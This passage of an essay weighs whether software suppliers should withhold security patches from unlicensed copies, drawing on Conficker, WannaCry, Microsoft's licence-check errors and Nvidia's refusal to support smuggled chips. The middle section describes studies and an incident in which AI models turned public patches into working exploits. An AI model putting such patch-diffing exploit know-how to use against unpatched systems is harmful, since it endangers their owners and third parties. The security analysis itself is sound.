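The authors also assumed that anyone who can get the patch installs it, but real users often don't. Greenstein (2024) reported that, among more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations between 2000 and 2018, some 57 percent used server software with severe security flaws even when secure versions were available. Many of these organisations had IT staff, so a household with a pirated copy of Windows is unlikely to have done better. If buyers don't install their patches, a licence protects them less, and withholding patches gives pirates less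 reason to buy one. Open distribution would also protect fewer machines than the model predicts, unless the supplier installs the patches automatically.

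## How unpatched copies harm other people

Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it a negative externality. For example, a factory owner who pollutes a river saves money but harms the people downstream. An unpatched computer can have a similar effect. Its owner saves some trouble, or its supplier gains some leverage by refusing the patch, and strangers bear part of the harm. Schneier's objection in 2004 was about those strangers. The argument for withholding patches holds only if the harm to them is smaller than the benefit of refusing.

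### From one flaw to a network of hijacked machines

The Windows worm Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, is an unusually well-documented case. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Conficker used a flaw in every version of Windows then in use, and Microsoft had only just released the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how an infected machine tried one internet address after another until it found a computer that was online, unpatched and not behind a firewall. It then copied the worm to that computer, which started searching too.

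Each infected machine also joined a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Conficker machines generated 250 new web addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The attackers had to register only one of these addresses, so the defenders had to block them all. Microsoft and other companies formed a working group to block the addresses, and the attackers responded with a version that generated 50,000 a day. In April 2009 the attackers used part of the botnet to install a fake antivirus program priced at $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it.

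Most of the danger to licensed users fell on those who had not yet installed the patch, because every infected machine scanned for unpatched ones. A third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. From late December the worm could also spread through USB sticks and through shared network folders with weak passwords, so one unpatched machine in an office could infect a patched one. Botnet owners can also use infected machines to send spam or flood a website with traffic, and patching the victims' own machines does not prevent this.

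### Why patching only some users can backfire

When only the supplier knows about a flaw, attackers have to find it before they can use it. Once the supplier releases a patch, anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them to see what changed. People who install the patch are safe from that flaw, but everyone else faces attackers who now know where to look.

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and the supplier can't realistically hide it from them, since they can buy a licence like anybody else. Users who can get the patch are exposed only until they install it, but unlicensed users who are refused it stay exposed for as long as they keep the software.

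In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the comparison between patched and unpatched programs in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should reject, such as a number too large for the memory set aside for it. The usual fix is to add a check, and anyone who reads that check can work out what kind of input causes trouble in the old version. The researchers' software found the added checks, calculated inputs that would fail them, and tried those inputs on the unpatched program.

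The 2008 paper "Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" describes a way to compare a program before and after a patch and automatically generate an exploit, meaning a way of taking advantage of the flaw. This worked for all five Microsoft programs tested, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80 percent of the machines that checked for a patch. The paper concludes that people who have received a patch should be considered "armed with an exploit".

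Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated because a working attack takes many steps and the researchers had automated only one of them, in certain cases. The criticism is fair because Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" for any input that broke a chosen safety rule, which could include one that only crashed the program. But hackers had already been working backwards from patches by hand for years, so the dispute was about how fast and easy the work could become.

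AI systems can now do many of the steps that were missing in 2008. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic gave several models 21 Windows patches from January and February 2026, without the source code. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, found a way to crash the unpatched system for 18 of them and to take full control of it for eight. The researchers estimate that it would have finished all eight before any machine on a typical company update schedule had received the patches.

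The research group Epoch AI obtained a similar result against the Firefox browser using GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's source code before it ships them to users. Working from those fixes, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The page worked against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

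| Test | Patched software | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues | 5 Microsoft programs | Input that triggered the flaw in all 5 | Usually a few minutes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 18 Firefox patches | 8 working exploits | First in under an hour, all in about 12 hours |
| Xiao and colleagues | 21 Windows patches | 8 exploits giving full control | About $2,000 each |
| Ament and colleagues | 6 Firefox releases | All 6 compromised | About $1,000 each, within 48 hours |
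| Ament and colleagues | Google Chrome | None | About $100,000 in all |

These tests don't show that every unpatched machine will be compromised within hours. All 21 Windows flaws only gave more control to someone who already had some access to the computer, so none would have been enough for a worm. Attackers also have to find targets and avoid detection. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, and their attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw.

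Criminals have nevertheless begun to automate the process. In November 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google's security analysts found an exposed server on which AI agents compared web applications before and after patches, wrote exploits and ran them. It was the first time the analysts had seen attackers do this without a person involved. The analysts also complained about the large number of AI-written exploits that don't work.

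The fall in cost matters more to unlicensed users than the speed does, because a user who is refused updates will still be unpatched next year. When an exploit took an expert several weeks, attackers had reason to save the effort for serious flaws on very common systems. At $2,000 per exploit, smaller groups of unpatched machines and flaws that once looked unpromising become worth attacking. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those, and full control for one rated unlikely. These ratings are separate from the severity grades that Microsoft used for its licence exemption, but any supplier that gives unlicensed users only its most urgent fixes has to guess which flaws attackers will use, and that is becoming harder.

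Attackers may not need a patch to reveal the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, from little more than a rough idea of what it concerned. If a rumour is enough, a patch helps attackers less than it used to, which weakens the argument that patching only some users is worse than patching none. But it also means that unpatched copies are in danger whether or not a patch is released, so it doesn't support withholding updates from them.

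### Conficker and unlicensed software

Conficker also provides the best evidence on whether unlicensed software is associated with higher infection rates. Defenders took control of the web addresses that infected machines contacted and logged each connection attempt. Asghari and colleagues studied these logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

They counted the internet addresses that appeared in an average hour. Over longer periods they would have counted some machines several times, because many internet providers often change their customers' addresses. They then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. At its peak, the result ranged from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent, with a median of 0.1 percent. The true share of infected machines was higher, since not every machine makes contact in a given hour.

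Countries also differed in how many people used Windows XP and Vista, the main versions that Conficker could infect. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated

log(h) = a + b₁ × (technical development) + b₂ × (piracy rate) + error,

where h is the peak number of infections per user of a vulnerable version. Technical development is an index of a country's internet access, use and skills. They scaled both measures so that each coefficient compares a country one standard deviation above the average with one that is one standard deviation below it.

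The piracy coefficient was 1.7 in a logarithmic equation, so a high-piracy country had about 5.5 (e^1.7) times as many infections at the peak as a low-piracy country with the same technical development. The standard error of 0.27 gives a range of roughly three to nine times. Low technical development was associated with 2.2 times as many infections. Together, the two measures accounted for 78 percent of the variation between countries.

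The association is strong, but it is based on country-level figures, so it does not establish that the infected machines were the unlicensed ones. High-piracy countries may also have had other problems that the index missed, such as fewer people who could repair a computer. The piracy rates came from the Business Software Alliance, a software makers' trade group with an interest in high figures. Overstating piracy by the same proportion everywhere would hardly change the comparison, but larger errors in poorer countries could distort it.

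Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years, and infections in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn the owners of infected machines, but the researchers found no sign that infections fell faster there. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista, so the owners of infected machines were slower than other people to upgrade or replace their computers.

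Those machines remained a danger even after the attackers had lost control of Conficker. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15 percent of the IP addresses linked to GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. This figure is uncertain because computers' IP addresses change, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6 percent. Either figure is a large overlap, given that each infection affected only a small share of internet users.

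Asghari and colleagues concluded that security updates should install by default and go to all machines, including those with unlicensed copies.

### Refused patches, disabled updates and bundled malware

Pirated copies could be infected more often because the supplier refused them patches, because their users turned updates off, or because the copies came with malware (software written to do harm). Offering patches to everyone would directly fix only the first of these problems.

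Microsoft's policy of withholding some updates from unlicensed users explains very little of Conficker's spread, because unlicensed copies could get the patch too. Other restrictions may have contributed a little. For instance, a pirated copy of XP that never received Service Pack 2 would have lacked its firewall settings and been easier for a worm to reach four years later. Unlicensed XP users also couldn't use Windows Defender or the update websites. Nobody seems to have measured these effects, but they are much less direct than the effect of refusing the patch itself would have been.

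Disabled updates are a more likely cause. Asghari and colleagues write that people with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy. The researchers did not measure how many people did this, but it can't have been everyone, since the unlicensed machines that Athey and Stern counted were still connected to the update system. Conficker also disabled Windows updates, so updates may have been working on some machines until the worm infected them.

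Malware in the pirated copy itself is a separate risk. Someone who installs a cracked version of Windows is trusting a stranger with the whole computer. Athey and Stern traced most retail piracy of Windows 7 to a small number of widely shared hacks, so malware in just one of them could have reached very many computers. However, their finding does not establish that the popular hacks contained malware.

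Telang (2018), in *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, measured something close to this by following 253 people through 2016, using sensors on their home computers to record which websites they visited and what malware appeared. According to SC Media's *Study*, the 174 people who visited an illegal site at least once had an average of 1.4 malware files, compared with 0.7 for the others. Careless people may be more likely to visit such sites, so Telang also compared each person with themselves at different times, which removes the effect of any trait that stays the same. WeLiveSecurity (2018) reported that each doubling of the time someone spent on piracy sites was associated with 20 percent more malware.

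Telang studied sites that offered illegal downloads and video streams, not unlicensed Windows. His result makes bundled malware a plausible general reason why pirates have more infections, but a less convincing explanation for Conficker, which spread by itself over networks. Patches wouldn't have helped much against malware that users installed themselves, although Microsoft did distribute a removal tool through the same update system.

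Microsoft had not withheld this patch from unlicensed users, so the 5.5-fold difference does not measure the effect of refusing patches. Disabled updates and generally poor maintenance probably explain more of it. The difference is still relevant to a supplier considering refusal. Some unlicensed users were unpatched because they had turned updates off, but others installed the patches Microsoft offered, and a strict refusal would have left them unpatched too.

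### WannaCry and the free fix for Windows XP

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, struck on 12 May 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited in March for every version of Windows it still supported, from Vista to Windows 10. Customers running Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003 could get the fix only by buying "custom support". FactorDaily, citing the Financial Times, reported that this cost $200 per device in 2014, $400 the next year and $1,000 after that. This was a form of restricted patching, although customers needed a support contract rather than just a licence.

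On the day of the attack, Microsoft made the fix free for everyone. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called this "highly unusual" and said the company had made the decision with "the principle of protecting our customer ecosystem overall" in mind. In 2005, Lazar had given much the same reason for the licence exemption. In 2017, however, the fix reached most XP users only after the worm had begun to spread.

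Some of the press blamed Microsoft for the delay. Inquirer's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had held back a free update that could have protected computers from the attack. The infection figures only weakly support this criticism. Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* reported the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab's finding that 98 percent of infected machines ran Windows 7. Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's head of research, told Computerworld that the company had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of which looked like people infecting their own machines as a test.

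Ars Technica pointed out that Kaspersky could count only computers that ran its own software. The security ratings firm BitSight put the share for Windows 7 at 67 percent. On either figure, most of the infected machines had been able to get a free patch for two months. The withheld XP patch can therefore account for only a small part of the damage, although the low count for XP doesn't prove that XP was safe, since a worm's reach depends partly on which versions it was written to attack.

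Much of that damage fell on people who had no say in how the infected computers were maintained. In England the worm reached 81 health trusts and almost 600 doctors' surgeries, according to STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack*. Hospitals and surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,500 appointments, including 139 for possible cancer, and five hospitals had to divert ambulances. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that most of the affected computers ran Windows 7 without the update, even though the health service's technology body had issued alerts about patching in March and April.

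WannaCry is strong evidence that unpatched machines harm others, but it does little to show that refusing patches is the main reason machines are unpatched. A defender of withholding could reasonably use it to argue that refusal adds little to an existing problem.

Another argument is that the free fix was a mistake, because occasional free fixes may persuade some owners to stay on an old system whose other flaws remain unpatched. Microsoft patched XP again the following month, and Schneier's *Is Continuing to Patch Windows XP a Mistake?* quoted a 2014 essay that argued against an earlier exception of this kind. One alternative the essay gave was for Microsoft to insist that support had ended and encourage people to move to another platform. Seltzer had made a similar objection to patches for pirates. The objection is stronger for XP, because a customer who moves to a supported version becomes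 safer, while an unlicensed user who is refused a patch and changes nothing becomes less safe.

### How much a refusal would add

For a rough calculation using figures from Windows, suppose that a quarter of copies are unlicensed, as in Athey and Stern's sample, and that a third of users fail to install an available patch within a few months, as with Conficker. The results are only illustrative, because the two figures come from different years and versions of Windows.

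If the supplier offers the patch to everyone, and unlicensed users install it as often as customers do, 33 percent of machines remain unpatched. If the supplier refuses unlicensed users and none of them buys a licence, the figure rises to 50 percent. If unlicensed users are only half as likely as customers to install a patch, perhaps because many have turned updates off, about 42 percent of machines remain unpatched under the open policy, and refusal again raises the figure to 50 percent. So refusal increases the number of unpatched machines by between a fifth and a half.

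The effect on a worm can be greater than that. When an infected machine tries addresses at random, its chance of finding a victim is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so with 50% more of them the worm initially grows 1.5 times as fast. In the time it would have taken to double ten times, from one machine to about 1,000, it doubles 15 times and reaches about 33,000. With 20% more vulnerable machines, it doubles 12 times and reaches about 4,000. The gap narrows later as the worm runs out of machines to infect, but by then it has infected many licensed users who would have patched in another day or two.

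Refusal could still reduce the danger if it persuaded enough people to become customers. Let i be the share of unlicensed users who would install the patch if the supplier offered it, j the share of customers who install it, and c the share of unlicensed users who buy a licence because of the refusal. If the new customers behave like the old ones, refusal leaves fewer machines unpatched only when

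c × j > i.

If unlicensed users would install patches as often as customers do, refusing them updates can't reduce the number of unpatched machines through licence sales, even if every one of them buys a licence. If they would be half as likely as customers to install patches, more than half would have to buy a licence. People who stop using the software help more, because their machines are no longer exposed, but nothing in the Windows evidence suggests that either response would be nearly that common.

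The argument for withholding a patch from unlicensed users probably fails when a worm can exploit the flaw, because the harm is too great, unless very few of those users would have installed the patch anyway. The argument is stronger when attackers can exploit the flaw only after gaining access to the machine, since more of the damage affects only its owner.

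## How licence checks fail, and what they do to trust in updates

The calculations so far assume that a supplier knows which copies are unlicensed. Microsoft had to judge this for hundreds of millions of computers from the information each one sent. Its check identified tens of millions of copies running on stolen keys, but it also wrongly flagged some paying customers' copies as unlicensed. The way Microsoft delivered the check also made people suspicious of updates in general.

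### What the check compared

Owners had thirty days to activate Windows XP. Microsoft then checked that nobody had already used the product key on another machine, according to The IT Law Wiki. Later validation also used hardware details, such as the computer's make and model, hard disk serial number and network card address. Microsoft's server returned a result, and Windows either showed a warning or left the user alone.

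This works well when each key belongs to one computer. But a company or university with a volume licence could use a single key on all its machines, and large PC makers installed the same key on many computers. Pirates could copy these shared keys, so Microsoft needed other evidence to tell the copies from the originals, such as a manufacturer's key on a computer built by another company.

The check could wrongly fail a licensed copy, which Microsoft called a false positive, or wrongly pass an unlicensed one. Reducing one error often increases the other. In 2006 Alex Kochis, a licensing manager at Microsoft, gave the example of a key stolen from an American university that ended up on more than a million PCs in China, as Computerwoche reported. Blocking such a key catches all the pirated copies that use it, but it also fails every computer at the university until somebody changes the key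 there.

### How many copies failed, and how many failed wrongly

By July 2006, Microsoft had checked about 300 million copies of Windows XP, and some 60 million had failed. Kochis attributed about 80 percent of the failures to stolen volume keys. He said only a "fraction of a percent" of the failed copies had turned out to be genuine, but Computerwoche pointed out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of copies.

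In January 2007, Lazar put the false positive rate at "less than half a percent". Press reports disagreed about what this was a percentage of. InformationWeek's *Microsoft May Have Mistakenly Pegged Half A Million As Pirates* applied it to failed copies and got up to 571,000 people. Neowin's *22% of Windows Installs Pirated, 2.6Million of that Genuine?* gave 2.6 million, which is half a percent of everyone who had taken the check since July 2005. InformationWeek also applied the 22.3 percent failure rate to all 512 million users since the launch, but Microsoft's statement, quoted in Softpedia's *In the last 18 months, 914,177 units of counterfeit Microsoft software*, gave that rate for the nearly 400 million checks in 2006.

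| If the half percent applies to | Genuine copies wrongly failed |
|---|---|
| Failed checks in 2006 (22.3% of 400 million) | Up to 446,000 |
| Failed checks since launch (22.3% of 512 million) | Up to 571,000 |
| All checks in 2006 | Up to 2 million |
| All users since launch | Up to 2.6 million |

The lower figures are more likely, because Kochis had also spoken of failed copies, and InformationWeek corrected its estimate after publication. But Microsoft probably missed some errors. Kochis said in Microsoft's *Follow up* that the company investigated possible false positives when it received a report with enough detail, so a customer who ignored the warning or bought a second licence would not have appeared in its count.

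Microsoft also defined a false positive narrowly. According to Computerwoche, Kochis counted failures caused by dishonest sellers and repair shops as correct. He wrote that an owner's "being surprised does not make the validation failure erroneous." He was right that those computers had the wrong key. But a repair shop's customer may well have paid for a licence, and penalising people who have already paid does not help a policy meant to make people pay.

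The economist Ashish Arora described a similar problem in a comment published with Athey and Stern's study. He knew from experience that Microsoft treated a laptop as unauthorised if it did not regularly connect to the network of the institution that had licensed its software.

There is little independent evidence on the error rate. In *WGA is a mess*, Bott (2006) reviewed complaints on Microsoft's support forum and found that a McAfee security tool had triggered false counterfeit notices for a full month. According to Slashdot, 42 percent of 137 problem reports over two weeks came from people running genuine Windows. That figure isn't comparable with Microsoft's figure of half a percent, because people with genuine copies had more reason to complain.

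Microsoft improved the check over the following years. In November 2006 it previewed a third result, "indeterminate", for copies the check could not classify, according to Softpedia's *The WGA is undecided*. Computers that produced unresolved errors then no longer received counterfeit warnings. Bott had given the programme an F for 2006 and 2007, but by 2010 he found false positives "practically nonexistent", according to a passage that a Microsoft employee quoted.

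Deceived buyers made little use of the remedy Microsoft offered them. By InformationWeek's count, 114 million users had failed the check by January 2007, but only 56,000, about one in 2,000, had filed the counterfeit report that Microsoft required for a free or cheaper copy. Lazar was pleased with the number because the reports helped Microsoft find dishonest sellers, but so few users filed them that they did little to distinguish deceived customers from deliberate pirates.

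### The weekend when valid copies failed

Microsoft designed the check to pass every copy if its servers went down. This protects customers during an outage, but not when a working server returns the wrong result, as happened on 24 August 2007.

Microsoft explained the following week that staff had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. The servers did not yet have a related change to the encryption of product keys, so they rejected copies that should have passed. Staff reversed the mistake within thirty minutes and expected this to fix both activation and validation. It fixed only activation, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice that validation was still failing. According to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007), the problem lasted from about 3:30 on Friday afternoon, Pacific time, to about 11:15 the next morning, and fewer than 12,000 systems failed.

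That was a tiny share of all Windows computers, but owners of the affected machines had no way of knowing that Microsoft was at fault. A software consultant in Germany, commenting under the company's explanation, described accusing a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the licence key, and said both were still angry. Support staff told some customers that the servers might be down until Tuesday, although Microsoft had already repaired them. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* reported that a similar fault had occurred in October 2006, and that some users were now threatening to switch to a Mac or to Linux.

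The copies that failed the check could still get security updates. Microsoft had made that exemption for pirated copies, but here it also protected paying customers from Microsoft's own mistake. If Microsoft had withheld all patches from copies that failed, thousands of customers would have been unable to patch for most of a day, and a longer failure during an outbreak like Conficker could have done serious damage.

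Errors like these also limited how harsh Microsoft could make its other penalties. CRN's *Microsoft Called 'The Biggest Hacker In China'* reported that Microsoft replaced Vista's reduced-functionality mode with a black desktop background after the check had flagged legal copies in several incidents.

### Small error rates and large numbers

Suppose that 500 million copies of Windows are in use and 100 million of them are unlicensed. If the check wrongly fails one licensed copy in a thousand, the supplier can truthfully call it 99.9 percent accurate for paying customers, but it still rejects 400,000 of their copies. If it also misses one unlicensed copy in ten, it accepts 10 million pirated copies.

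The share of failed checks that are mistakes depends heavily on how common piracy is. In a country with a million copies, 3 percent of them unlicensed, the same check would correctly fail 27,000 copies and wrongly fail 970, so about one failed copy in 29 would belong to a paying customer. If 60 percent of the copies were unlicensed, the check would correctly fail 540,000 and wrongly fail 400, and the share would drop to about one in 1,350. So if a supplier withheld patches worldwide, a failed copy would be most likely to belong to a paying customer in the countries where piracy is rarest.

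Repeating a licence check makes it more likely that a licensed copy will wrongly fail at some point. Windows 7 repeated its check every ninety days by default. If each check had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly failing a copy, about 2 percent of licensed copies would fail at least once in five years. Real errors are not independent, since a bad server or a faulty antivirus tool causes many at once. Most owners could also clear an error by validating again. But a supplier that refuses critical patches after a single failed check would need a much lower error rate than one that only shows a warning.

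### Pirates whose copies passed

Pirates also found ways to pass the checks. Shortly before Windows 7 went on sale in 2009, somebody leaked a key that Microsoft had issued to the computer maker Lenovo for the most advanced edition. Microsoft promised in *Windows 7 OEM Product Key Leak* that nobody would sell a PC with that key. It gave Lenovo a new one, so Microsoft could treat every copy that used the old key as unlicensed without causing any of Lenovo's customers to fail the check.

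Microsoft had fewer options with a Dell key that leaked within weeks of being sent to the company. It never discontinued the key for Dell's own use, and millions of legitimate computers came to depend on it. Because the key alone couldn't show that a copy was pirated, Athey and Stern could count a copy as pirated only if the key appeared on another company's computer, or on a Dell that had left the factory without Windows.

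More technical methods attacked the check itself. One popular program loaded false licensing data before Windows started, so Windows treated the copy as genuine. Its makers claimed millions of users, though Athey and Stern thought this kind of piracy was extremely difficult to measure. Microsoft showed users of the Lenovo key a warning every thirty minutes and fixed their desktop background to black. Within a few weeks, websites were publishing instructions for removing both.

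A supplier can therefore tell licensed copies from unlicensed ones in most cases. That is good enough for sending reminders or withholding a media player, but it is a weak basis for withholding critical patches, because skilled pirates are the people most likely to get around the check, while deceived buyers and customers whose valid copies failed by mistake may not understand why they failed.

### Anti-piracy software delivered as an update

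Microsoft used its update system to deliver the software that displayed piracy warnings. CIO reported that by June 2006 Microsoft had labelled this software "high priority", and that most machines downloaded and installed it automatically. People had good reason to expect a high-priority update to make their computers safer, but this one mainly protected Microsoft's revenue.

Users then discovered that the software contacted Microsoft every day. The company said the pilot version did this to find out whether and how often to show notices. Microsoft's *Misperceptions about WGA* says that the company removed the daily check at the end of June and rewrote the licence agreement to explain the software more clearly. The same post denied a rumour about a "kill switch" and promised that Microsoft's anti-piracy technologies "cannot and will not turn off your computer". Seven months later, Windows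 Vista went on sale with its reduced-functionality mode. Computers in this mode still started, so the promise was technically true, but it was unlikely to reassure users who remembered it.

Brian Johnson of Los Angeles sued Microsoft in the summer of 2006. He and other plaintiffs accused the company of passing off anti-piracy software as a critical security update and of collecting information without permission. They also argued that installing it breached the Windows XP licence agreement and amounted to trespass on their property. Microsoft's lawyers warned that a class action could involve tens of millions of customers and hundreds of millions of dollars.

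The plaintiffs lost an important ruling in June 2009. Microsoft's licence agreement said the company would not collect personally identifiable information without consent, and its online glossary counted IP addresses as such information, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Washington Court Rules that IP Addresses Are Not Personally Identifiable Information* (2009). Judge Richard Jones held that the glossary was not part of the agreement, and that an IP address identifies a computer rather than a person. He also found that the anti-piracy tool was part of Windows XP and not separate software, BetaNews' *Windows XP WGA validation 'spyware' case dismissed* reported. In January 2010 he ended the attempt to bring a class action. He dismissed the case in February, a day after both sides had agreed to drop it, according to TahawulTech.

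Microsoft won without a trial on whether the label had misled its customers. That same month, it nevertheless labelled the new, optional anti-piracy update for Windows 7 "important" instead of "critical", Johnston reported.

### Silent changes and black screens

In September 2007 the newsletter Windows Secrets reported that Windows Update was changing its own files without asking, even on computers whose owners had turned automatic updates off. Hale (2007) asked Microsoft and reported in *Is Microsoft Doing a Stealth Update?* that the newsletter was wrong about those computers, because the program did not change itself if users had turned the service off completely. But it did change itself if users had chosen to be notified of updates and decide for themselves whether to install them, and many of those users reasonably thought that this setting covered every change.

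One of Hale's readers, who had to vouch for his company's computers in audits, asked whether he could still claim to know about every change to them. A Microsoft employee argued in a blog post that the complaints were misplaced, since the program had always updated itself and logged each change. He was equally annoyed with Microsoft for giving its critics something to use against it. He also mentioned a journalist's worry, plausible after 2006, that silent updates would open the way to silent anti-piracy features.

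The angriest reaction came from China in October 2008, when Microsoft began turning the desktop background black on computers there that failed its licence check. Users could restore their wallpaper, but it turned black again every hour until they installed genuine software, according to Scientific American's *The China syndrome*. Few people reported black screens on the first day, and the protests were largely about what Microsoft's action implied about who controlled users' computers. "The computer is mine!" wrote a blogger quoted in InternetNews' *Chinese Fury Over Microsoft's Software Checks* (2008). Computerworld's *Chinese blast Microsoft over 'black screen' piracy notice* (2008) reported that Dong Zhengwei, a Beijing lawyer, complained to the Ministry of Public Security and called Microsoft "the biggest hacker in China".

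Dong told The Washington Times (2008) that the plan implied Microsoft could "hack all its users, not just the pirates". Some users with legitimate copies turned their own screens black in protest. A senior official at China's copyright agency also criticised the plan and said Microsoft's prices were too high, according to InternetNews' *China Official Blasts Windows Anti-Piracy, Prices* (2008). Dong had a point about the technology, because any supplier that can install a patch on a computer can also install something the owner doesn't want. People accept this only while they trust the supplier to use that power for their benefit.

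### Whether users turned updates off

Nobody seems to have published figures on update settings before and after any of these disputes, so there is no direct evidence that they led people to switch updates off. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Microsoft thought piracy kept people away from updates. Jeff Williams, who managed its malware protection centre, said in 2009 that people in countries with many counterfeit copies were hesitant to use Windows Update, and he blamed this for higher infection rates there. ITBusiness.ca's *Pirated Windows software boosting malware infection, says Microsoft* reported that China, Brazil and France all had more piracy and less use of Windows Update than the United States. People might have stayed away because they feared the licence check, but slow connections or sellers who had disabled updates would produce the same pattern in a comparison between countries.

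Microsoft's infection figures did not fit the explanation well either. Its malicious software removal tool cleaned 6.7 computers per thousand runs in China, against 8.2 in the United States and 8.7 worldwide, according to Infopackets' *Malware Rates linked to Windows Piracy*. But Microsoft distributed the tool through the update system, so the count probably underrepresented people who avoided updates, and the true Chinese rate could have been much higher.

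The disputes probably discouraged some people from updating, given that Asghari and colleagues also described users of pirated copies turning updates off out of fear. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because a great many unlicensed computers were still connecting to Microsoft's update system in 2011 and 2012.

### What Microsoft could learn from computers that connected

Those connections gave Microsoft a fairly detailed picture of where unlicensed copies were running and how people had obtained them. Microsoft would have lost that information by driving pirates away. Athey and Stern's data came from the licence checks on computers enrolled in automatic updates. Each check recorded the product key, the edition of Windows, the computer's make and model, and the city and country of its internet connection.

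The piracy rate was below 3 percent in Japan, close to 60 percent in Russia, Brazil and China, and nearly 80 percent in Georgia. The top twelve keys accounted for over 90 percent of the observed piracy, and each of the top five accounted for more than a tenth.

Athey and Stern doubted that Microsoft could easily have stopped most piracy by blocking the few keys involved, because pirates would probably have moved to other keys, and plenty were available. For instance, the Toshiba key for a cheaper edition had also leaked, but pirates used it much less while better editions were free. Microsoft could recognise pirated copies so easily partly because it treated them mildly. If it had refused them security patches, their users would have had a stronger reason to disguise them, and the check would have become less accurate.

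The same data lay behind Athey and Stern's finding that income mattered little once they allowed for the quality of institutions. For 95 countries, they estimated

piracy rate = a + b × log(income per person) + other factors + error.

With income alone, b was −0.151, so a country with twice the income per person had a piracy rate about 10 percentage points lower. Adding an index of a country's economic and political institutions reduced b to −0.082. Adding patents, broadband and interest rates as well reduced it to −0.026, too small to distinguish from zero. Sydney and Moscow had almost the same income per person, but their piracy rates were 15 percent and 56 percent. The evidence that institutions matter is reasonably good, though the final estimate may understate the role of income, because rich countries also tend to have more patents.

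Athey and Stern tested the effect of blocking the Pirate Bay in Britain, India and Finland. They calculated how many of the computers that first appeared in the data each month ran pirated Windows. They compared Britain with France and Ireland, India with several neighbours and other large emerging economies, and Finland with the rest of Scandinavia. New piracy did not fall noticeably in any of the three countries after the block.

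Both researchers were consultants to Microsoft and depended on the company for data that outsiders could not easily check. A high piracy rate would have suited Microsoft, but they counted cautiously, and the Pirate Bay result did not make the enforcement campaign look good.

A supplier that refuses updates to unlicensed copies would find this kind of measurement much harder, because many pirates would stop connecting. The share of unlicensed copies in its data would then fall even if piracy had not, and the supplier could easily mistake that for success. An AI developer trying to learn where unauthorised copies of its model were running would face the same problem if operators made contact mainly to get updates.

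Keeping the update system open to everyone doesn't remove the privacy objection, because the supplier learns about pirates by collecting information from every computer that connects. Users accepted this data collection more readily when they received a patch in return than when it led to a black screen.

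## What happened when other suppliers withheld updates and support

Pescatore argued that Windows pirates could find antivirus software anywhere but could get patches only from Microsoft. Withholding an update has little force if the operator can find a substitute or manage without it. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run many of the leading AI models, is a recent test case. The United States bars it from selling its best chips to China, but smugglers take them there anyway, and Nvidia says it will not support the smuggled chips.

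The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which data centres install in servers. The US government banned sales to China of two models, the A100 and the newer H100, in September 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so the law requires that part of its refusal. A Windows pirate could buy a licence, but the owner of a smuggled H100 can't pay Nvidia to make it legitimate. The refusal can only lead buyers to stop buying restricted chips or settle for a weaker chip that they are allowed to have.

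### What Nvidia says it refuses

On 24 July 2025, Nvidia responded to a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of its AI chips had entered China illegally. A spokesperson told CNBC that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically" (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*, 2025). Nvidia made a similar statement to Reuters that month, adding that only Nvidia and its authorised partners could provide the support customers need.

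Nvidia became more specific in March 2026, after American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China. It said in a statement that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems", as quoted in Zuhair's *SuperMicro Allegedly Smuggled $2.5B in NVIDIA Chips to China With Fake Servers*. In May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quoted the same refusal. By the end of July, the refusal also covered updates. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* said diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates".

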